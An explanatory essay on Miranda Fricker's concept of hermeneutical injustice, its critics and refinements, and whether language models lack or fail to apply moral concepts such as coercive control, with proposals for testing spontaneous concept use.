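# Hermeneutical injustice and gaps in the moral concepts language models learn

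## Hermeneutical injustice, and how a language model learns words

Hermeneutical injustice is the wrong that people suffer when they cannot make an important experience understood, to themselves or to others, because their society's shared concepts developed without them. The term comes from hermeneutics, the study of interpretation. The philosopher Miranda Fricker first presented the account in an article, *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation* (2006), and gave the full version in her book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). She defines epistemic injustice as a wrong done to someone as a knower and distinguishes two forms. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a hearer to believe a speaker less than she deserves, as when police officers discount a witness because he is Black. In hermeneutical injustice, the speaker or hearer lacks a concept that even a trusting listener would need to understand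 what happened.

Philosophers have since applied the idea to many groups. Clanchy (2023), in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits*, lists work on groups including ill people, asexual people, asylum seekers and victims of domestic abuse. More recently, philosophers have applied it to artificial intelligence. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn words from text that people have already written, and Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, argue that such systems can commit both kinds of injustice. Whether they are right depends on what Fricker's account requires, which is easiest to see in her central case.

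### Carmita Wood's unemployment claim

In 1966 Carmita Wood took a job in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University, and five years later she became the first woman to work as an administrative assistant there. The promotion put her in regular contact with a distinguished professor. According to the accounts Clanchy collects, he brushed against her breasts while reaching for papers and stood in her line of sight jiggling a hand in his pocket. By 1974 she had chronic arm pain that several doctors could not relieve. She asked for a transfer, did not get one, and quit.

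New York paid unemployment benefits to people who had resigned only if they had a good reason. An official at the Department of Labor asked Wood why she had resigned. In the version Fricker takes from Susan Brownmiller's memoir of the women's movement, Wood did not know how to describe the episodes and said her reasons were personal. The department turned her down, and she went to Lin Farley for help. Farley headed the women's section of Cornell's Human Affairs Program, which offered courses on matters of public interest.

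Farley had already heard much the same story from her students, according to Baker's (2005) collection of documents with commentary, *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement*. In the autumn of 1974 Farley taught a class on women and work, found little to assign, and asked the students to talk about their own jobs instead. Every woman in the room had at least once quit a job or lost one because of men's behaviour. Karen Sauvigné, a colleague of Farley's, later recalled that when Wood came in with her account, the staff and students realised that they had all had such an experience and that none of them had ever told anyone.

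They decided to hold a speak-out, a meeting at which women testify in front of other women, and needed a name for the problem to publicize it. Blakemore, in *Until 1975, Sexual Harassment Was the Menace With No Name*, describes them trying out "coercion" and "intimidation" before they settled on "sexual harassment". The women had a wide range of conduct to cover, and neither of the first two words fits a man who brushes against a woman while he reaches for papers. The phrase went into a press release of 3 April 1975, one of its earliest appearances in print. A month later, 275 women came to the speak-out and about twenty of them testified. The phrase reached a national readership in August, when the *New York Times* ran Nemy's *Women Begin to Speak Out Against Sexual Harassment at Work*.

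The sources disagree on small matters, such as how many children Wood had (Clanchy says two, Baker four), and on a more important one, who called her reasons "personal". The press release *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation* (Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné, 1975) attributes the word to the state agency, which had also called her reasons "non-compelling". If that is right, Wood may have told the officials a good deal, and they recorded it under the closest category they had.

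Several philosophers now doubt Fricker's claim that Wood could not make sense of the experience even to herself. In *White Feminist Gaslighting*, Berenstain quotes hearing transcripts in which Wood called the professor a "dirty old man" who treated women as "second-class citizens and inferior beings". Wood is also lucid in the press release, where she compares pinching and leering at work to bad lighting and poor ventilation. But she made that statement after meeting Farley's group, so it cannot establish what she could have told an official the year before. Before she left, she had complained to the professor's superior, who dismissed the complaint. This is better evidence, because it shows she knew that something was wrong and who was doing it. Clanchy therefore rests the case only on the exchange with the official, which is the safer reading.

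### The definition and its parts

Fricker's short definition is that a hermeneutical injustice occurs when a gap in a society's shared means of interpretation puts someone at an unfair disadvantage in making sense of her social experience. In 2017, she and Katharine Jenkins defined it as occurring when someone tries but fails to make a significant social experience intelligible, to herself or to others, and hermeneutical marginalisation is a significant cause of the failure. The later definition has the advantage of covering Wood even if she was never confused about her experience.

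The gap is in a community's hermeneutical resources, which are the concepts, words and stories its members share for making sense of experience. Beverly, in *Speak No Evil*, describes the collective understanding as an intersection, so a concept familiar to one group but unfamiliar to the rest is not part of it. A person can still say something about an experience that falls in a gap. Wood could have said that the professor made her uncomfortable, but people feel uncomfortable at work for many reasons, few of which would persuade a benefits office, so that concept suited her purpose poorly.

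A gap by itself may be only bad luck. Fricker gives the example of a man with a medical condition that affects his social behaviour, at a time when nobody can diagnose it. He suffers because he lacks a concept, but she does not call this an injustice. Wood's case differs because women were hermeneutically marginalised, meaning that they had an unequal part in the practices that form shared concepts, such as law, journalism and scholarship. Men held most of the positions from which a new term could become official, and conduct that mainly affected women had no such term. Fricker also requires that the person who suffers the injustice belong to the marginalised group. Clanchy argues that this excludes some genuine victims.

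In Fricker's account, the professor lacked the concept of sexual harassment as much as Wood did, and may not have understood what he was doing. He still suffers no hermeneutical injustice, because the gap does not harm him. It even benefits him, since it lets his conduct pass as flirting. Berenstain doubts his supposed innocence, given that he had tried to stop the university from hiring Wood and then campaigned against her. But the argument holds whether or not he was innocent, because nothing he wanted depended on anyone's having the concept.

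Wood's income depended on the official understanding why she had left her job. Clanchy imagines that New York had instead paid everyone a generous basic income, whether or not they could explain why they had left a job. Wood would then not have needed the official to understand her, and this particular injustice could not have happened, although the harassment would have been just as bad. The disadvantage in Fricker's definition comes from a missing concept together with an institution that makes something important depend on it, which is why the official, who also lacked the concept, lost nothing.

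Fricker separates systematic cases from incidental ones. Wood's case is systematic because women had less part in forming concepts, along with less power in work, politics and much else, so they were likely to meet similar gaps in many areas of life. Fricker's incidental case is Joe, a character in a novel. He is an educated straight white man who is stalked by another man and whom the police fail to understand. Joe suffers a real injustice, but only in one part of his life, and society otherwise understands him well. Berenstain objects that Joe's case is not accidental, because the belief that men cannot be victims of stalking or sexual violence belongs to the same system of ideas about gender that harms women. She has a point about where Joe's trouble comes from, but the distinction can survive if "systematic" describes only how much of a person's life the marginalisation affects.

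No one in these stories has to act in bad faith. Fricker (2017), in *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice*, insists that a hearer may try in earnest to understand and still fail, because the cause is structural and individual effort does not remove it. A patient listener who suspects that the speaker has a sound account but lacks the concepts to express it can make up for part of the gap. Fricker thinks the rest of the remedy is a society with enough equality that new gaps do not keep forming. On her account, a hearer who understands but pretends not to commits a different wrong, though she allows that there is no sharp line between lazy or self-interested denial and an honest failure to understand.

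### Earlier Black feminist work

Others saw before Fricker that power affects which experiences have names. In 1892 Anna Julia Cooper argued that accounts of Black women's condition lacked accuracy and fairness because white men had the predominant influence on the "world of thought", an idea close to hermeneutical marginalisation. Hortense Spillers wrote in 1984 of a "lexical gap" where an understanding of Black women's sexuality should have been. Patricia Hill Collins described controlling images, stereotypes that make racism, sexism and poverty look natural. Her idea adds that a ready-made falsehood may already occupy the place where the needed concept should go, a possibility that the word "gap" tends to hide.

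Black women had also been analysing harassment at work long before 1975. Berenstain draws on oral histories by the anthropologist John Gwaltney, in which Nancy White, who had worked for wages for more than sixty years, explains that white men molested Black women because nobody could stop them, and that white women saw it and kept quiet. Baker counts three African Americans among the six women whose lawsuits produced the leading federal rulings of 1974 to 1976: Paulette Barnes, Diane Williams and Margaret Miller. Barnes and Miller first filed complaints of both race and sex discrimination, and Baker argues that knowing the law on race discrimination helped them to recognise sex discrimination. The first ruling in Barnes's case came in August 1974, some months before people at Cornell sought a phrase for a press release. She lost, as did four of the other five women at first, before judges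 who held that the problem was personal. A higher court reversed the decision in Barnes's case in 1977.

Berenstain criticizes both the citations and the analysis in Fricker's 2007 book. By her count, the book cites no Black women. It treats the harassment of "women like Carmita Wood" as a matter of sex alone, although race, poverty and immigration status strongly affect who is exposed to harassment and who gets a hearing. It also dates the understanding of harassment from a meeting at Cornell, although Brownmiller, in the chapter Fricker used, remarks on how many of the early plaintiffs were Black. Berenstain calls the result structural gaslighting, meaning conceptual work that hides the link between a harm and the oppression behind it, whatever the author intended. Wood's race is uncertain. Several writers describe her as Black, while Berenstain cites a 1940 census entry that lists her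 as white and adds that her objection stands either way.

Fricker has described her influences differently. In *An Interview with Miranda Fricker* (2018) she says that she drew inspiration and support from discussions in feminist philosophy, and traces the issues to Marxism. In her 2017 essay she adds postmodernism as the other influence of the time, and mentions no Black feminist writer when she explains where her ideas came from. Berenstain seems to be right about the history. The criticism affects Fricker's definition less, and Kay and colleagues, who acknowledge the criticism, keep her framework and build on it. But the history changes how one should read her main example. Barnes could describe what had happened to her and call it discrimination, but the judge would not accept that. The people who need a concept can have it and use it well while those who make a decision lack it, which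 is one of several kinds of gap that later writers have distinguished.

### How a language model learns words

Coercive control, a more recent concept, is a pattern of dominating a partner through monitoring, isolation, threats and rules. Each act can look trivial when a victim reports it on its own. The concept lets her describe the whole pattern, much as "sexual harassment" let Wood describe what had happened to her.

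If a woman describes such a partner to a chatbot, the reply depends on how developers made the model behind it. They start with a corpus, a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and split it into tokens, short strings of characters that may be whole words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is small when *p* is near 1 (about 0.1 for *p* = 0.9, using natural logarithms) and large when *p* is near 0 (about 5.3 for *p* = 0.005). An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the penalty. This is next-token prediction, and pretraining repeats it across the whole corpus, which for current models contains trillions of tokens.

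Suppose the corpus holds 1,000 nearly identical passages about a man who reads his partner's messages and decides whom she may see, and each passage ends by naming his behaviour. In 900 of them the writer calls it jealousy, in 5 coercive control, and in the rest something else. If each name is a single token, the total penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match these frequencies, 0.9 for jealousy and 0.005 for coercive control. This result doesn't depend on whether "jealousy" is a good description of the man.

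Real models are less crude than this, because their probabilities depend on all the preceding text. "Coercive control" may be the most likely continuation after a page in the style of a domestic-abuse charity's leaflet, but very unlikely after a page of an advice column. The prompt, the text a user gives the model to respond to, therefore strongly affects which vocabulary the model uses. This is a problem in cases of hermeneutical injustice, because a person who lacks a concept will not write a prompt in the style of people who have it.

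After pretraining, a model continues text but makes a poor assistant, and it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore add preference tuning. In a common form, paid raters choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. This stage brings in the raters' sense of what a helpful or suitable answer is, along with their own concepts.

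Fricker's account gives reason to worry about this. Law, journalism and scholarship, where marginalised groups have had a smaller part, also produce much of the text on which models train. Kay and colleagues argue that models trained on text from the web are more likely to reproduce the voices that dominate there. One of the wrongs they describe, generative hermeneutical ignorance, occurs when a system lacks the interpretive frameworks to understand people's experiences. They make a philosophical argument with examples and do not measure how often any of this happens. Like the official at the Department of Labor, a model without those frameworks would lose nothing by the gap, while the person talking to it might lose a great deal.

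There is also reason to doubt that a model trained on a society's text inherits that society's gaps, since the text can include the words of the people who had to fill them. On Beverly's description, a society's shared understanding is an intersection, limited to what its members have in common, whereas a corpus also contains material that is not shared. It can include the judge's opinion that harassment is a personal matter, along with the plaintiff's brief, the transcript of the speak-out and the press release of April 1975, all of which someone has since put online. A model's training data may therefore contain concepts that most people in the society never learned or would not accept.

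## Four ways a group can lack a usable concept

Fricker's book described one situation, a gap in the concepts a society shares. She and her critics have now described four. A needed concept may be absent, so that no one has it; unshared, so that only the affected group has it; refused, so that others know of it but will not use it; or crowded out, so that people apply a distorting concept in its place. An unshared concept needs a different remedy from a refused one. No single author gives exactly this list, and some would deny that all four are hermeneutical injustices.

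### Absent concepts

Fricker treats Carmita Wood's story as a case where the concept was absent. In *Epistemic Injustice and The Preservation of Ignorance* (2016), she describes Wood as upset and intimidated, and aware that neither word captured what was happening to her. Fricker argues that there was no concept for the experience because women had so small a part in forming shared concepts, and that Wood was as badly equipped to interpret it as everyone else. The remedy is for people who have had the experience to discuss it with each other and create the missing concept.

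Rebecca Mason, in *Two kinds of unknowing* (2011), disputes that the experience ever mystified Wood. She argues that a woman who seeks out feminists to talk to already has a fair idea of what is wrong. Goetze (2018), in *Conceptual Responsibility*, replies that Brownmiller's account is too vague to show whether Wood was confused, and that the theory does not depend on the answer because one can imagine a Wood who was. This reply is logically fair, but if philosophers have to imagine the best-known example of an absent concept, real examples may be rare.

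### Unshared concepts

Mason mainly objects that Fricker describes the concepts of dominant groups as everyone's. Women may have a good account of their experience while employers and officials have none, and the word "collective" obscures this difference. Medina (2013), in *Imposed Silences and Shared Hermeneutical Responsibilities*, similarly argues against attributing a gap to a whole society. Gaps exist between particular people, and a group may talk fluently among themselves about something outsiders cannot follow.

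Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, shows that much of this dispute depends on what "collective" means. Let *A*, *B* and *C* be three groups' stocks of concepts. Medina takes Fricker to mean the union, *A* ∪ *B* ∪ *C*, which contains every concept that anyone has. Mason and Kristie Dotson take her to mean a single stock that everybody depends on. On either reading, a group that had worked out its own concept could not suffer hermeneutical injustice. On Medina's reading, the concept would already be in the collective stock, and on Mason's and Dotson's, no group could have a concept of its own. Fricker answers that she meant the intersection, *A* ∩ *B* ∩ *C*, which contains only the concepts all the groups share. In June 1975 "sexual harassment" was in the union, because Farley's group used it, but not yet in the intersection.

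Goetze calls it hermeneutical dissent when a marginalised group produces its own concepts despite its exclusion. The example is Tyler Ford, an activist who is agender, meaning without a gender, and has written about strangers desperate to categorise them. Ford and many people in LGBTQ+ communities understand the experience, but the strangers do not. Whether this wrongs Ford depends on what the harm of hermeneutical injustice is, and Fricker wavers between two answers. Sometimes the harm is cognitive, because the person cannot understand her own experience, and sometimes it is communicative, because the person cannot get others to understand it. Goetze treats both as forms of one harm, which is that an important experience is unintelligible when it matters. Ford suffers the communicative form, as Joe does when he goes to the police.

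The form of the harm depends on who has the concept, and Goetze works through the combinations. Several examples concern Wendy Sanford, an upper-class Republican who became depressed after her son's birth. She blamed herself until a friend took her to a feminist meeting in 1969, where she learned about postpartum depression. Goetze invents the later episodes in her story.

| Goetze's term | The person has the concept | Her own group has it | Another group has it | Example |
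|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effacement | No | No | No | Wood, as Fricker tells the story |
| Isolation | Yes | No | No | The last survivor of an indigenous culture, whose neighbours do not share his understanding of hunting |
| Separation | No | No | Yes | Sanford before the meeting |
| Ghettoization | Yes | Yes | No | Black immigrants to Britain who saw themselves as citizens |
| Exportation | Yes | No | Yes | Sanford explaining her depression to her conservative husband |
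| Obstruction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sanford, by now a feminist, talking to people who resist the idea |

When only some groups have a concept, it needs to spread to the others. Goetze asks hearers to doubt their own concepts when they can't make sense of a speaker, and to understand what she means before they criticise it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks this isn't enough. She compares individual virtue to private charity in a society with mass poverty. She wants groups to mix more, with equal access to education and fair representation in politics, academia and journalism.

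A group may also have good reason to keep a concept to itself. Fricker cites an interview in which the novelist Alice Walker recalls growing up under segregation in the American South. Her parents taught their children to see white people as "very stunted" and discussed them as if they were the weather. Explaining this to white people could have been dangerous and would probably have achieved nothing.

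### Refused concepts

A concept spreads only if people are willing to learn it. Gaile Pohlhaus, in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice* (2012), starts from two ways in which knowers are social. They are situated, meaning their position affects what they notice and need to explain, and interdependent, meaning they rely on one another to know things. People in a weak position develop concepts for what they have to deal with, but those concepts are of little use in a courtroom unless the people in charge adopt them. The people in charge can refuse, and they have a motive to, since the concepts might show them who is harmed by their advantages. Pohlhaus calls this refusal willful hermeneutical ignorance.

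Her example is the trial of Tom Robinson in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which Fricker had used to illustrate testimonial injustice. A white woman in Alabama falsely accuses Robinson, a Black man, of rape. He ran from her house, and the prosecutor treats this as a sign of guilt. Black people in the town know why an innocent man would run. The jurors could learn the reason from any of them, but they convict Robinson.

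Dotson calls the wrong done to the speaker in such cases contributory injustice. The hearer relies on prejudiced concepts even though better ones exist, and so stops the speaker from adding to what people generally know. A juror of this kind keeps the interpretation of Robinson's flight that he already has.

Fricker accepts that hearers are sometimes to blame, but holds that a hearer who resists is responsible only for his own part in a structural injustice. She also separates hermeneutical injustice from what Charles Mills called white ignorance, a motivated failure among white people to grasp facts about race. For example, British films about the Second World War left out Black soldiers. Everyone had the concepts needed to include them, but knowledge was missing. Fricker allows that the two overlap when a dominant group blocks the concept itself.

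More explanation will not do much for people who refuse to use a concept they have already had the chance to learn, so something has to make refusing harder. The judges who called harassment a personal matter in the mid-1970s had heard the women's lawyers argue otherwise. After a higher court reversed the ruling against Paulette Barnes in 1977, the judges below it had to follow the decision even if they disagreed with it.

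### Concepts crowded out by others

Falbo (2022), in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, points out that all these accounts assume that somebody lacks a concept. Her counterexample is the case of Brock Turner, a Stanford University swimmer who sexually assaulted an unconscious woman, Chanel Miller. Everyone involved had the concept of a rapist. Yet Turner's father wrote to the judge mostly about his son's sporting and academic record, and a childhood friend wrote that Turner was no monster and that rape on campuses "isn't always because people are rapists". Turner faced up to fourteen years in prison, but the judge sentenced him to six months in jail, and he served three.

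Falbo explains this by arguing that another concept, "golden boy", already applied to Turner. A golden boy is a privileged, athletic, promising young man who supposedly does no wrong. People also tend to picture rapists as strangers or monsters, so the two concepts look like opposites, although their definitions allow a man to be both. Falbo takes the resulting inference from the philosopher Kate Manne: golden boys are not rapists, Turner is a golden boy, so Turner is not a rapist. The inference is valid, but its first premise is false. Some people considered the description "rapist" and dropped it because "golden boy" defeated it. For others, "golden boy" pre-empted "rapist", and the question never arose. They could still be competent with the concept "rapist", much as someone can know what fruit is without realising that an avocado is one.

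The friend's reason for not calling Turner a rapist was that he was no monster, though a careful speaker could have avoided the word for legal reasons, since the charges were of felony sexual assault. That legal explanation does not apply to Falbo's second case. In 2017 a sixteen-year-old boy filmed himself having sex with a girl who was slurring her words, and sent the video to friends with a message calling it rape. A judge refused to have him tried as an adult, and mentioned his good family, his rank as an Eagle Scout and his chances of attending a good college.

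Falbo divides Fricker's definition into three conditions. The victim or others cannot understand the experience, the people concerned do not share the concept they need, and marginalisation causes this gap. Miller's case meets none of them, because she knew what had happened and everyone understood her accusation. Falbo concludes that the definition is too narrow. She calls the familiar cases negative hermeneutical injustice. She calls cases like Miller's positive hermeneutical injustice, because they result from the presence of distorting concepts.

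One could conclude instead that Miller suffered a different wrong. Fricker says that the racist who has every concept available lacks the discipline to apply them, which is a fault in how he forms beliefs. Miller's case also looks like testimonial injustice, since people gave Turner's side too much credit and hers too little. Falbo answers that they doubted Miller because her account conflicted with their idea of a golden boy. Falbo seems right about the cause, and the cause affects the remedy whatever one calls the wrong. People who resolved to trust women more would still think that golden boys do not rape, and would face the same conflict in the next case.

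Miller was never in doubt about what had happened, but Katharine Jenkins argued in 2017 that myths about rape and domestic abuse can mislead victims too. She uses Sally Haslanger's distinction between the manifest concept, the official definition people would give if asked, and the operative concept, the one they follow in practice. A law may define rape by the lack of consent while most people recognise it only when a stranger uses force. A woman whose boyfriend rapes her may then know the word and accept the definition, yet not think it applies to her. Similarly, someone whose operative concept of domestic abuse requires physical violence will not apply it to a partner who controls her money and decides whom she may see. Jenkins can keep more of Fricker's definition than Falbo does, because on Jenkins's account an adequate operative concept is missing. Arlene Lo has applied Haslanger's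 distinction to children who suffer abuse. Bartlett's *Children and Marginalization* (2022) amends Lo's use of the distinction but agrees that such children suffer hermeneutical injustice if adults deny them the concepts they need.

If the official definition is sound, the remedy is to bring practice into line with it, for instance by publicising ordinary cases instead of sensational ones. Sometimes the official definition is worse than the concept people use in practice. Until 1991 English law did not generally recognise rape within marriage, so a wife who called it rape had a better concept than the courts. Falbo thinks displacing a distorting concept takes a social movement, and points to the campaign after which people in North America came to apply "marriage" routinely to gay couples. The example fits her argument imperfectly because the campaign also changed the legal definition.

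### How far the four kinds hold up

The kinds overlap, as one of Fricker's own examples shows. Caribbean immigrants who came to Britain after 1948 regarded themselves as British citizens. Mike and Trevor Phillips, whose history of the period Fricker quotes, recall that white people talked of accepting or rejecting the immigrants, who did not think that was Britain's choice to make. Fricker presents "black British citizen" as a concept that the immigrants had and white Britons lacked. But white Britons knew all three words, and she adds that they resisted combining them. One could equally say that they refused the concept, or that the idea of admitting outsiders crowded it out, and all three descriptions may be true, even of the same person.

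This happens because "absent" and "unshared" describe who has a concept, while "refused" describes why others do not use it and "crowded out" describes what they use instead. The four labels work better as a list of possible diagnoses than as a classification.

It still matters why someone doesn't use a concept. Suppose a woman tells a police officer about the rules her partner sets for her, and he writes down "jealous boyfriend". He may never have heard of coercive control, he may have learned about it in training and thought it nonsense, or he may believe in the concept but have thought of jealousy first. His notes would look the same in each case. To find out which is true, someone would have to mention coercive control to him. If the mention alone changes his report, the idea of jealousy had crowded the concept out. If he needs an explanation, he lacked the concept. If he understands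 the explanation but still won't use the concept, he is refusing it.

Motives are harder to establish than this suggests. Hänel (2021) answers a critic who worries about treating all ignorance that comes from ideology as willful, and who hesitates to say that someone caught up in an ideology should have known better. Victims can reject a concept too. Goetze imagines a woman in a conservative community in the 1990s who has heard of sexual harassment and thinks progressives made it up. In a sense she refuses the concept, but she does so because people around her routinely ignore or silence women's experiences.

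Some cases fit none of the four labels well. An abused child may lack a concept that every adult around her has, so the concept is neither absent nor confined to her own group. The labels also cover only concepts, and *What Are Hermeneutical Resources?* questions whether words, concepts and ways of communicating are all that people use to interpret themselves. Charlie Crerar, whom Goetze cites, would add "expressively free environments", settings in which people can speak openly. A woman and her hearer may both know the right word, and she may still be unable to say it in front of her family.

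### What makes a gap unjust

Fricker first described the gaps as underwritten by prejudice, a phrase that Beverley notes left room for interpretation. On Fricker's account, a hearer can fail to understand in good faith, so the phrase cannot mean that someone's prejudice must cause each failure. Fricker explained in 2016 that prejudice usually enters earlier. When people persistently disbelieve members of a group, the group's ideas do not reach the shared stock, and its members become hermeneutically marginalised. Years later, an unprejudiced official may then fail to understand one of them.

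A looser test would require only that others unfairly fail to meet someone's strong interest in being understood. Fricker's wording partly supports this, since she describes the harm as being unable to communicate something that it is particularly in one's interests to communicate. The test would cover Miller without any argument about gaps. Fricker's man with the undiagnosed condition needs others to understand him as much as Wood did, so under this test, whether they wrong him would depend on what anyone could have done. He would have a complaint if doctors had neglected the condition because mostly poor people had it.

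Two cases from Goetze show how much the choice of test matters. A woman in the 1990s lacks a proper grasp of sexual harassment because of oppression, while a woman in ancient Greece lacks the concept through bad luck, since nobody had developed it. But women had little part in Greek law or politics, so if marginalisation is the test, her case looks unjust too. On the looser test, whether it is unjust depends on whether anyone owed her a better understanding and could have provided it.

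The looser test is hard to apply because the word "unfairly" requires a theory of what people owe one another. Marginalisation is easier to check, since we can find out who sat on the courts and edited the newspapers. Falbo keeps it as a condition by broadening it to include unequal influence over how people apply and revise concepts. It may be better to treat marginalisation as strong evidence that a failure of understanding is unfair than to make it part of the definition.

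### Class, and claims by dominant groups

Berenstain complained that Fricker left poverty out of Wood's case. Class also raises a wider objection to the framework, since officials often understand poor people perfectly well and still turn them down because of the rules or the budget. A defender can answer that marginalisation applies to class as readily as to sex or race. Goetze notes that journalism, law, politics and academia are relatively elite professions, so people without money have had a small part in forming shared concepts. This answer works for people whom others misunderstand, but it doesn't help a claimant whom the official understands and still refuses, because she needs money for rent rather than a new concept.

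The opposite worry is that dominant groups will claim to be victims of hermeneutical injustice. Medina says that privileged white people are often unable to make sense of their own place in a society organised by race. He thinks this harms their own knowledge but wrongs other people. Fricker agrees that they are not victims of the injustice, because their ignorance works to their advantage. Her reply handles claims about a group's general position better than claims about a single experience, since Joe, whom she counts as a victim, is an educated white man. To assess a claim about a single experience, one would have to ask what the person needed others to understand and why those others did not.

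Members of dominant groups can also remove a concept in the name of equality. Falbo cites Luvell Anderson on movements that urge people to move beyond race. Anderson argues that a colour-blind politics would erase the concept of race, which people of colour still need to explain what happens to them.

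## What it means for a language model to lack a moral concept

A chatbot may give a textbook definition of coercive control on request and then fail to recognise it in a woman's account of her husband's rules, offering advice about jealousy instead. Asking for a definition may therefore be a poor test of whether a language model has the concept. It is a reasonable test for people because someone who can define coercive control can usually recognise a case of it. Several writers now claim that language models commit hermeneutical injustice or pass it on, but they disagree about what goes wrong when this happens.

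### Ignorance, access and erasure

*Equity Bias* (2026), which proposes an ethical framework for AI design, claims that AI systems commit hermeneutical injustice when they lack the concepts to interpret marginalised people's experiences. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) places the fault in the training data when the text available in a language lacks the words or concepts a community needs.

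The "generative hermeneutical ignorance" of Kay and colleagues is broader, because it covers misportrayal as well as absence. Their example is a set of pictures from the image generator Midjourney, discussed by a blogger in 2023, in which a time traveller takes group selfies with people of past eras. Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors beam at the camera like modern Americans, and Spanish conquistadors smile beside Aztec warriors. People can correct misunderstandings between themselves by talking, but Kay and colleagues think a model's misunderstandings are harder to correct, because models lack the bodily and cultural knowledge that people get from living.

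They use "hermeneutical access injustice" for cases where a system gives people unequal access to information. Kazenwadel and Steinert, whose study they cite, asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, how many people died in particular airstrikes. For a strike on alleged members of the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, the model gave a lower average figure in Turkish than in Northern Kurdish. For Israeli strikes, it gave a higher average figure in Arabic than in Hebrew. These discrepancies are a serious fault, but they concern facts. Someone who reads a false death toll may have every concept she needs, and Fricker treats missing knowledge as a different problem from missing concepts.

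Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, adds "generative hermeneutical erasure". He argues that models trained mainly on Western text present Western explanations as if they were neutral, and that communities which come to depend on these models gradually lose their own ways of making sense of things. He borrows Wittgenstein's idea that some concepts work like hinges, which people hold fixed while they ask about other things. A community that loses such a concept also loses the questions that depended on it. Mollema locates ignorance in what a system produces, access injustice in a user's failure to understand or express something, and erasure in the shrinking differences between what different groups can think. Erasure would be the gravest of these harms and the hardest to establish, because it is a claim about how people change over years.

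### The Akan example

Mollema illustrates erasure with four concepts of the Akan people. *Okra* is what gives life to the body, and *sunsum* is an activating principle in the person. *Mogya* is blood as the social nature of a human being, and *ntoro* is a spiritual inheritance from the father. He grants that a chatbot can define these words, since explanations of them are online. On 7 July 2025 he asked ChatGPT what gives life to the body, what drives a person, why humans are social beings, and how fatherhood shapes children. According to Mollema, the answers draw on Western biology, Christianity and popular culture and never mention the Akan concepts.

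Four questions asked on one day are weak evidence about a system whose answers can vary from one run to the next. The questions also don't indicate who is asking. The same words could come from a philosophy student in Accra or a child in Ohio with biology homework. Mollema also assumes that the model can define the concepts, so he tests only whether it uses them.

The example is still useful because it describes a case the simple claim leaves out, where the concept is somewhere in the model but an ordinary question does not elicit it. A better experiment would vary what the question reveals about the person asking, and two studies have done this with simpler material. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) tested whether models use the units of measurement that fit a user's country. With no cue, the models almost never inferred the user's background, but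 after a single indirect cue they did so about 80% of the time. They chose the right units 30 to 60% of the time without any cue, and this improved much more slowly. A model may therefore be able to infer that a user is Ghanaian and still answer as if she were not.

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compared English prompts that named a culture with prompts in the local language that did not. Models often did better when the prompt named the culture, but their answers were also more stereotyped. A model told to answer as an Akan elder would probably use the concept of *okra*, but perhaps in a stereotyped form.

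### From defining a concept to using it

Suppose a woman writes to a language model that her husband reads her messages, keeps her bank card and sulks for days if she visits her sister. He has never hit her, and she wants to know how to make him less insecure. A tester could use her message to check four abilities separately, giving the model progressively less help over the first three tests.

| Step | What the tester asks | What counts as a pass |
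|---|---|---|
| Define | What is coercive control? | The answer describes a pattern of domination that need not include violence |
| Select | Which fits this case: jealousy, coercive control, poor communication or none of these? | The model picks coercive control here, and something else for a husband who is only insecure |
| Name unprompted | What is going on in this marriage? | The model brings up coercive control |
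| Draw consequences | What should she do? | The advice treats the rules as one pattern and does not help him enforce them |

A model uses a concept spontaneously when it applies the concept to a plain description without being given the word. Spontaneous use matters most for hermeneutical injustice, because a woman who lacks the concept cannot ask for its definition or put it on a list of options. The description has to be plain for the same reason. If the tester writes that the husband "isolates" and "monitors" his wife, those words already give the model part of the answer.

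A woman might describe her husband's rules to a language model without knowing the term "coercive control". One model could name it and then suggest that she reassure him by sharing her location. Another could leave the term out but tell her that the rules form a pattern, that the lack of violence does not make them harmless, and that he may read this conversation too. The second answer would probably help her more that evening, but she would not learn the term, which she could use to find other women's accounts or to explain her situation to an official. A tester should therefore score whether a model names the concept separately from whether it applies the concept in its advice.

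The tester also needs cases where the concept does not apply. Otherwise a model that called every quarrel coercive control would get full marks.

### Experiments that separate the steps

The closest experiment to this test is in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues. They first explain why a few exam questions can show that a person understands a concept. An interpretation of a concept marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and people misinterpret concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get the definition wrong and write bad haikus too. There can therefore be a small set of questions, called a keystone, that a person can answer correctly only if their whole interpretation is correct. A model may misinterpret the concept in ways no human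 would, so it can answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong about other examples. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even when they had defined a concept correctly, they misjudged whether something was an example of it in about 27% of cases. Guessing would be wrong half the time, so this is an error rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 equals guessing. They failed 40% of the time when they had to produce an example, and equally often when they had to edit one. The examples for the psychological biases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and these posts are similar to what the woman might write.

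The results cover defining and selecting but not spontaneous use, because the question given to the models names the concept. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are also well behind current ones. As evidence that people would do better, the researchers give examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make.

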